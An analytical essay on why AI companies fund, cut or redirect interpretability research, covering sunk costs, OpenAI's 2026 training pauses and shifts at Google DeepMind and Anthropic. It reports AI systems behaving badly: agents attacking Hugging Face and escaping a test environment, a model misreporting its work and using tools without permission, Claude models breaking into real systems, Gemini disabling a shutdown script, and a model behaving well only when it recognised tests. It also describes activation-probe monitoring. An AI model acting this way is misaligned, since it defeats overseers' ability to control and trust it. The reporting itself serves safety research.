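The company continues only if the chance of success is above 42%, while society would gain from continuing at anything above 23%. Either a $14 million grant or a way to charge outsiders about 47% of what the method is worth to them would be just enough to save the project in the example. Goodfire attempts roughly the second when it sells interpretability to other developers.

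A company can also pay to find out more before it decides. Suppose the first $10 million of the remaining work would show whether the method is a dead end or has a 60% chance of success, and the two are equally likely. The company then spends the other $40 million only on a promising method, and gains $6 million on average:

0.5 × (0.6 × $120 million − $40 million) − $10 million = $6 million.

The overall chance of success is still 30%, but continuing the project cautiously is now better than stopping it. A company that keeps a few researchers on a problem that looks unprofitable may therefore be making an ordinary investment, and one that shrinks a large team to a small one hasn't necessarily given up.

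### Cutting research to meet a target

Executives sometimes cut research they expect to pay off. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 in depth. Most said they would not start a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the current quarter. According to *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*, about 80% would cut research, advertising or maintenance in ways that could hurt the company later, and more than half would delay a project they knew was profitable.

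Research is easy to cut because American accounting rules generally treat it as an immediate cost. A company that is $10 million short of its target can close the gap by postponing $10 million of experiments, and outsiders may not notice the damage for years. Harvey observed that the executives were very cautious about adjusting their accounts but "felt O.K. in doing things that sacrifice long-term value."

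The survey is limited evidence about research. The 80% figure combines research with advertising and maintenance, so some executives may have been thinking only of advertising. They were also describing what they would do, not what they had done. The researchers collected the answers in late 2003, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were still recent, which probably made executives more reluctant to adjust the accounts and more willing to cut real spending.

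Interpretability teams could face the same pressure, but cutting them would save the largest companies relatively little. Eliminating a $200 million annual budget would have reduced Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 by only about 9%.

### What happens after a share offering

Selling shares to the public may change a company's research even if no one orders a cut. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew and stayed private. A simple comparison could mislead, because a company might withdraw when its prospects are poor. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ index while each company was gathering orders from investors, since a falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of its inventions years later.

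As an invented example, suppose 90% of companies complete their offering when the market rises and 70% do when it falls, and that the rising-market group's later patents are 8% worse on average. The market changed whether a company went public in only 20 of every 100 cases. If going public explains the whole difference, it must have lowered the quality of those companies' patents by about 40% (8% ÷ 0.2).

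The real effect was about that large. Stanford GSB (2013), the business school where Bernstein worked, reported that patent quality fell by about 40%, based on patent data from nearly 2,000 companies. Quality here mostly means how often later patents cite an invention. The companies kept patenting at a similar rate, but their work became less ambitious. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less valuable work.

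However, the newly public companies also hired new inventors and bought more outside innovation. Some of the research they lost may therefore have continued at startups they later acquired. AI companies already have this option in interpretability, as OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire shows.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, too recently for anyone to see a similar effect. Its researchers can now become rich without staying, which might lead to the kind of departures Bernstein found. But he also found a smaller decline at companies whose chief executive chaired the board and so had a more secure job. Anthropic's founders are more secure than almost any of the executives he studied, because public shareholders can't vote them out. Interpretability teams also publish papers more often than they file patents, so even a large decline in their work might not appear in patent data like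 his.

### The long decline of corporate science

Large companies were doing less basic science long before the current AI boom. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) found that company scientists in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. They also estimated how much investors valued this science by comparing what investors would pay for companies that were similar except in how much science they did. The estimated value of science fell over the period, while the value of patents held steady.

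Companies still needed science to make products, since their new patents went on citing scientific papers at the same rate as before, but they increasingly left the research to others. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, linked the decline to globalization and to companies concentrating on fewer kinds of business. A company that makes a single product is less likely than one with many businesses to find a use for an unexpected discovery, and will more often see a competitor or another industry benefit from it.

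This fits the economic argument about external benefits, and it suggests that Alphabet, which sells advertising, cloud computing and much else, should be more patient with basic research than a company that mainly sells one family of language models. Anthropic's large share of the published interpretability work is evidence against this. The figures also stop in 2006. Since then AI companies have hired scientists and published far more than the figures would have led one to expect, although some have become more secretive again. Companies evidently do fund basic science when they expect it to lead to something valuable or help them recruit, but they can stop when their expectations change.

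### Persisting because of money already spent

Companies also make the opposite mistake and keep investing in things they should give up. It is hard to show that sunk costs are the reason, because a company that spends more on something usually had better reasons to believe in it. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by studying mergers in which the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares.

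Suppose a company agrees to buy a competitor for 10 million of its own shares when each is worth $50. If a rising stock market lifts the share price to $55 before the deal closes, the purchase costs $550 million instead of $500 million. The buyer can't back out, and the extra $50 million has little to do with how well the two businesses will work together, so it shouldn't matter years later when the buyer considers selling the business.

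Guenzel found that when market movements raised the price of an acquisition, the buyer was less likely to sell the business later. Buyers with a cost shock at the 75th percentile sold at a rate 8% to 9% lower than those at the 25th. If ten of every 100 buyers would otherwise have sold in a given year, about nine would. Market movements that didn't change the price had no effect. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge, which suggests that people find it harder to abandon their own decisions than someone else's.

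The effect is modest, and Guenzel studied acquired businesses, not research projects. But if it also applies to research, projects with a powerful sponsor should be hard to cancel. Olah, for example, could protect an interpretability project at Anthropic for longer than its results justify. A successor would probably find the project easier to stop.

Among large technology companies, Meta's Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, is the best-known example of persistence. Meta's accounts show that the division's operating loss grew every year, from $6.6 billion in 2020 to $19.2 billion in 2025, and totaled about $84 billion. Meta cut roughly a tenth of its jobs in January 2026 but kept the division going. The losses alone don't show whether this is a sunk-cost mistake or a long bet that may still pay off. Mark Zuckerberg chose the project, renamed the company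 after it, and has enough votes to override objections, so he closely resembles the executives in Guenzel's study who held on too long.

Reality Labs also shows that a company's willingness to lose money is weak evidence that it will support research with public benefits. In 2025 the division lost $200 million, equal to the entire hypothetical interpretability budget, about every four days. Meta accepted those losses because it hoped to own the next major computing device. Interpretability offers no comparable reward, so its funding depends on whether it is cheap, useful, or backed by an influential person who believes in it.

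### Research that Meta gave up and a charity took on

Announcements from AI companies can mean different things for research. A company may end a program, so that nobody there works on the problem anymore. It may disband a team but move the researchers to other groups, where they continue the work. Or it may hold back a product while continuing the research behind it.

In 2023, Meta disbanded a team of about a dozen scientists who had built a language model for proteins, used it to predict the structures of more than 600 million of them, and given the results away. The Financial Times reported that August that Meta had done so as it concentrated on AI that could make money. The team's leaders continued the work at a startup called EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024. In November 2025, the startup's team joined Biohub, a research organization that Zuckerberg and his wife,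 Priscilla Chan, fund as philanthropists.

Meta closed its protein research program, which had mostly benefited biologists and done very little for a company that sells advertising. Zuckerberg evidently thought the work was worth paying for, since his charity later funded it. Outside shareholders couldn't have forced him to close the program, so his view of what Meta was for had probably changed.

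OpenAI stopped its robotics research, a decision that became public in 2021. Its team had taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, said the company could make faster progress in areas where it had more data. OpenAI later returned to robotics, so a firm can end a program and start it again when the technology improves.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all kept interpretability programs, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from one method, sparse autoencoders.

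### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company later dissolved, is probably the clearest case of a company depriving costly safety research of resources. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned, among other things, to use AI to automate interpretability. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

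Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share of the company's computing capacity would have shrunk, because the 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If capacity later grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4% of the total. It was also unclear whether the team would control a fifth of the mid-2023 capacity at all times or receive that amount spread over four years.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

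The breakup had another cause besides cost. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive six months earlier, so he would have had difficulty staying whatever the budget. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the team's requests, some of which came before the dismissal. OpenAI was raising money and spending heavily throughout this period, so it had the money for the work. But chips were scarce, and the team seems to have lost out because the company had more profitable uses for them.

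The interpretability research survived. In June 2024 OpenAI published the team's work on a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4's activations into 16 million features. Leo Gao led that project and later the one on sparse circuits. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar alignment research. An outsider counting teams would have recorded the end of a major safety effort, even though the number of interpretability papers might have changed little. Neither count would include what was probably the greater loss, the large experiments that nobody could run without the promised chips.

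### Other closures

OpenAI closed two more groups with safety-related names. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and freer to publish. In February 2026 Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, about half a dozen people who promoted the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI gave most of them similar work elsewhere in the company and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist.

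Neither closure could have saved a company of OpenAI's size much money, and neither group did interpretability research. Their loss may still matter, because people on a separate team can raise unwelcome views with management that they might keep to themselves in a product group. The closures are better evidence about whether OpenAI wants independent advice than about whether it abandons expensive research.

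Meta made larger cuts in October 2025, eliminating about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at its research lab FAIR. It spared the newly formed group building its next major models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told employees that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. FAIR continued with fewer people.

Financial pressure doesn't explain these cuts well. If each of the 600 jobs cost Meta $1 million a year, the cuts saved $600 million, less than 1% of the roughly $72 billion it spent on data centers and other capital projects that year. Meta had also been offering some AI researchers enormous pay packages. It was willing to pay for AI research, but it wanted more of that research to improve its next models. Interpretability researchers have more to fear from such a change in priorities than from a bad quarter, because a company can decide even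 during a boom that their work doesn't contribute enough to its main product.

### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed its most valuable work for the sake of safety. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it temporarily stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that a new model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

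OpenAI was following a rule it had adopted earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model with critical capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework also lets the company's leaders reject their safety advisers' recommendations, so the rule did not guarantee a slowdown. But a company will find it embarrassing to ignore a rule like this once it has published it.

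OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives the fullest account of which work stopped. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

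OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost, but its accounts give a rough upper limit. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion. Total costs were therefore about $19 billion for the quarter, or $2.9 billion every two weeks. The pause affected only part of that spending, and OpenAI could use some of the idle chips for other work. Losing time to competitors may have hurt the company more, but its accounts don't record that.

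The article also reports that some commenters thought OpenAI's pause was fashionable marketing, while others suspected that companies might start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives from a real concern for safety. But investors were already disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, so it was an awkward time to announce a delay for show. The attack on Hugging Face was also real, and another one could have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and new regulation, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused.

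The pause also increased OpenAI's use of interpretability. Its new monitoring system first runs probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, on every token the model produces. The probes pass suspicious activity to more expensive automated investigators, and people may have to halt the work if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. OpenAI reportedly failed to deliver the computing it had promised the Superalignment team for a distant danger, but it accepted a large continuing cost after its own agents caused an embarrassing attack.

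OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It first gave the model to a small group of organizations and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a few trusted testers. For this product, the safeguards delayed some revenue and restricted some uses but left most of the market open.

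### A second pause and a canceled release

On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after an agent had escaped from a restricted test environment the previous weekend. The security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

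This time OpenAI gave up a training run entirely. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the company wouldn't restart the affected run and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task. OpenAI couldn't recover the money it had spent on the old run, so abandoning it is consistent with ignoring sunk costs. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running, which protected its revenue.

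Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks alone. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

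Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a real commercial cost for OpenAI, though a smaller one than it may appear. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or opens services without permission, so the faults that made the model unsafe would also have made it harder to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. It therefore still had new products to sell. It was also short of computing power, and earlier in September had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily.

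Competition makes a long pause much more expensive than a short one. If OpenAI stops for six months and Anthropic doesn't, customers can switch, but a pause that every leading developer joins costs each of them less. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in a September staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. Agreement may be difficult to reach. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman wrote in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime." So far OpenAI has accepted weeks of delay alone, and nobody yet knows whether it would accept a year.

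### Models that companies keep for themselves

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe.

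A company that keeps its best model internal loses the subscription revenue but can still use the model to write code, run experiments and build a successor, which may be worth more than the lost sales. Anthropic's business plan already depends on using AI to speed up AI development. Withholding a model therefore shows that a company will give up some revenue for safety, but not that it will give up its competitive position.

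Withholding a model from release also changes who can do interpretability research on it. Outsiders can test a public model through its text and sometimes notice when its behavior doesn't match the developer's claims, but they can't do this with a model they have never used. If the most dangerous models stay inside the companies, the public will depend almost entirely on the companies' own researchers, and on any evaluators the companies admit, to find out what those models are doing.

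## Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their interpretability research

In 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and then Anthropic stopped treating a full explanation of neural networks as their main goal and turned to safety problems they could help solve soon. These changes are the closest available test of whether profit, researchers' beliefs or something else decides what the companies study, because both teams explained their reasons publicly and Google DeepMind's team also published the results that had discouraged it.

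Both teams also have a stake in how people explain the changes. Researchers would rather say that evidence persuaded them than that a manager did, and a company would rather say it made the changes to improve safety than to increase sales.

### Google DeepMind's year of sparse autoencoders

In a 2024 progress update, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. The team hoped that SAEs would turn any list of activations into concepts people could understand, which would make many other problems easier. It measured progress by how closely an SAE could reconstruct the activations using only a few features.

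The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered in practice. If one SAE loses 15% of the information in the activations and a newer one loses 10%, a researcher still doesn't know whether the newer one can detect a lie. In December 2025, Smith and seven teammates wrote that they hadn't learned much in their first six months of this work about whether SAEs could do what they hoped. They thought they would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks.

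### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported such a test in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model is faking good behavior, SAEs should already let researchers do something new on an easier problem. They tested SAEs on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful.

The researchers used Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, and trained detectors on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from a public collection of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

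They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on these prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do that.

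The score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the probe reads | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Activations rebuilt by an SAE | about 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Activations rebuilt by an SAE with extra training on chats | about 0.998 | about 0.96 |

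On unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary probe misordered about 1 in 1,000 pairs, while a probe using the SAE's version of the same activations misordered about 1 in 20. The SAE had evidently lost some relevant information.

The researchers also built detectors from individual SAE features. A detector using one feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

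SAEs did help in one way. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. A probe could have learned this shortcut without anyone noticing. The team removed such patterns before the final comparison. The probe beat the SAEs in that comparison, but its excellent score was partly due to them.

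The test also didn't show exactly what was wrong with SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and if it isn't, a detector limited to a few features could lose the comparison even with a perfect SAE. The team said it was now much less sure that a perfect SAE should have won. It called the probing results "disheartening" but didn't think they justified a change of direction on their own.

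Similar results from other researchers convinced Google DeepMind's team to give SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study led by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, found that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding SAEs to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in data. Other groups had reported poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Google DeepMind's team suggested that the whole field had invested too much in SAE research.

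The team didn't say that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the study by Kantamneni and Engels, likewise says it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious kind of SAE, as long as people don't take hope for better SAEs as evidence that current ones work well.

### What pragmatic interpretability means

In December 2025 the team applied the same lesson to interpretability in general. In what it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. They choose a measurable task on today's models to stand in for that problem, called a proxy task. They try the simplest methods first and develop a new one only if those fail.

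Smith and his teammates took their main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, it found that the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a vector that represented the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

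The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite all the work put into them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda described this as one of the cases that influenced him.

In another of the team's examples, the researchers did not need access to the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and could disable a script that was going to shut it down before it finished. It sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, although its behavior looked like an instinct for self-preservation. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the math, the model always complied.

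The team said it changed course when it did because models had begun to behave in ways worth studying, such as recognizing tests and exploiting flaws in their tasks. Complete explanations of networks still seemed far off, and the errors SAEs made showed no sign of disappearing. The researchers also thought very powerful AI might arrive within two to five years, and they particularly valued work that could help by then. They still considered full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some people, but thought the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical tasks.

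### Anthropic's audits and new priorities

Anthropic went on using interpretability to check models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations *h* into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the error

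‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list. An SAE also compresses and rebuilds activations, but it produces a list of features that someone still has to interpret. Here the compressed version is already in English.

This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that reads like English but means something else. The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions contained correct information, and found that they became more informative as training went on. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

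On December 3, 2026, Lindsey explained that the Anthropic team had also moved away from full explanations over about a year. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of his reasons is that companies may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, a monitor has to read them to catch problems there.

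Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate misbehavior that has already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases from that summer. On July 30 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a contractor's test environment gave them internet access by mistake. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in one of its tests.

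Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor security and to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task. Investigators can see from a log of a model's actions that it broke into a system, but they may not be able to tell whether the model understood that the system was real. Lindsey argues that interpretability is a natural way to answer such questions.

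OpenAI has made no equally clear change. It published its ambitious work on sparse circuits in late 2025, as Google DeepMind's team was turning away from full explanations. After its security breaches in 2026, it added probes to its monitoring and made Goodfire an embedded assessor. But The Information reported that Altman also took an interest in Goodfire's neuron research, which is among the most ambitious work in the field. OpenAI seems to have added urgent work without giving up the older aim.

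### What each explanation predicts

Commercial pressure, disappointing results and urgent safety problems could each have led the two teams toward more practical work, but the evidence for each would look different.

| | Commercial pressure | Disappointing results | Urgent safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When products need the work or money is tight | After methods fail tests | After models misbehave |
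| Researchers outside the companies | Continue as before | Lose confidence too | Change if they can study the same problems |
| Kind of work | Cheap to do or easy to sell | Whatever performs best | Audits and investigations, even expensive ones |

The order of events at Google DeepMind fits well with the explanation that disappointing results led the team to change its research. The team reported its sparse autoencoder (SAE) results in March 2025, announced its new approach in December and described probes for Gemini in 2026. It had already suggested in March that developers could use probes as cheap monitors, but it presented this as a finding from the experiment.

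Commercial needs could have affected which results disappointed Google DeepMind's team. The team wanted to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a task that "other people cared about," and the task was detecting harmful requests, which a company that runs a chatbot cares about. The team still thinks SAEs are good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, and they might have seemed worth more investment if discovery had been the main test. There is no evidence that a manager chose the task, and researchers who cared only about safety might well have chosen it too.

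The timing of Anthropic's change fits a response to urgent safety problems. The first was that models could recognize tests, which made the company's safety results less reliable. The break-ins of summer 2026 probably made the work more urgent, but they can't have started the change. Lindsey's team had already helped audit Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and researchers had used natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6 before the break-ins came to light.

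Commercial pressure could have contributed to the shift over the same months. Anthropic was growing rapidly and preparing to sell shares, and Lindsey's announcement came only weeks after the company went public. Because the shift took about a year, neither the listing nor any single incident can explain all of it.

Academics who had no chatbot to monitor also lost confidence in SAEs, which commercial pressure alone wouldn't predict. Kantamneni and Engels did their study at MIT, though it wasn't fully independent because Nanda and Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind were coauthors. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, at HSE University in Moscow and other institutions, had no such connection. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), tested whether SAEs do better than random baselines, because a growing number of negative results had raised doubts.

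Some of these outsiders then joined the companies. Engels coauthored Google DeepMind's announcement with Smith, and Kantamneni helped lead Anthropic's natural language autoencoder project. Both doubted SAEs before they took those jobs, so the companies didn't cause their doubts, though the doubts may have made the companies more likely to hire them.

Neither company publishes staff or budget figures for interpretability, so outsiders cannot check whether either fell. Both still have interpretability teams. Anthropic's research page lists 35 posts from its interpretability team and 50 from its alignment team, but people could have moved from studying circuits to building monitors without the page changing.

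The new work sometimes saves money. An SAE is expensive to train, so a team that starts with prompts and simple probes will usually spend less per project, and probes also make products cheaper to monitor. But in December 2025 Google DeepMind released free tools that included many SAEs for its open Gemma 3 models, and a company mainly trying to cut costs would have had little reason to train them.

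Anthropic's new tools are harder to explain as a way to save money. A natural language autoencoder requires training two full-sized language models to study one, and Anthropic would presumably need a new pair for each major release. Anthropic also published the training code and finished versions for popular open models, which helps competitors and academics as much as Anthropic.

The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Anthropic had a test result of 0% misaligned behavior that it could have advertised, but its interpretability researchers replaced it with 8%. A company may still want to find a fault before its customers do, and the discovery didn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model. But a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to question such a favorable result.

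The commercial explanation would also have fit if Anthropic had made the opposite choice. The regulated markets Amodei hoped to win require deeper understanding than a probe provides, so pursuing them would have been a reason to continue the old program, while wanting cheap monitors right away would have been a reason to cut it. Anthropic's choice is therefore weak evidence of profit's influence.

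Therefore, the best explanations are disappointing results for Google DeepMind's change and urgent safety problems for Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's published failures probably also made it easier for Anthropic's team to leave its older program. Commercial pressure may have helped in both cases, since managers rarely object when researchers want to do something useful for the product, but both changes can be explained without it.

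A weakness of this judgment is that the evidence for safety comes largely from Anthropic. Lindsey emphasizes how much the company needs his team, which any research leader would like managers to believe. Still, the UK AI Security Institute independently reported one of the incidents, and Anthropic had little to gain from inventing the others. Google DeepMind's account is easier to trust because the team published its methods and scores, and was criticizing a technique it had spent much of the previous year working on.

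### Whether practical tests crowd out understanding

Some critics think the teams are sincere but mistaken. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter imagined Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had developed the theory, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

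The team's working rules show how this could happen. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising, though it allows more time for slow experiments. If researchers still have no proxy task when their time runs out, it recommends extending the project at most once. A five-year project to explain a network would fail every check in its first three years if it produced nothing useful until the fourth.

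Google DeepMind and Anthropic have two of the most influential interpretability teams, and both moved in the same direction within about a year. This matters more than if only one team had changed, because if universities follow them, there may be nobody left to do the slow research.

The team's best reply is that a practical test can measure understanding. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, researchers could succeed only by finding the goal planted in a model. A researcher who claims to understand why a model deceives people should be able to predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop the deception. Similarly, if a single direction in the activations causes a model to refuse harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

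Newton would have passed tests like these, since his theory predicted the motions of planets long before it had much practical use. The reply therefore works well against anyone who thinks interpretability shouldn't have to make predictions at all, but less well for research that hasn't yet produced a theory to test, which is what the critic had in mind.

Smith and his teammates also allow for research driven by curiosity. They describe a project, supervised by Lindsey, that began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a vector that seemed to represent the character. They could then ask a practical question: whether strengthening the vector would make a model harder to jailbreak. If they had begun by choosing a task, the project might have produced nothing.

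However, the team thinks Lindsey's group can reasonably explore this way partly because it is often the first to see inside a new model and has private training data. That makes it likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Outsiders don't have that advantage, so the team advises most of them to follow its limits more strictly. This is sensible advice for one researcher who wants results. But academics are freest to spend years on a question without a product, and the field could lose a lot if they all followed it.

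### What the neuron findings change

In autumn 2026, new research by Cammarata suggested that full explanations might be closer than either team had thought. He reexamined InceptionV1, the image model that had supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that are now common, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

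Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons would reconstruct the car feature from this combination. He now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published example.

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of a modern language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

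Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John," although its inputs alone make it seem to mix unrelated subjects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

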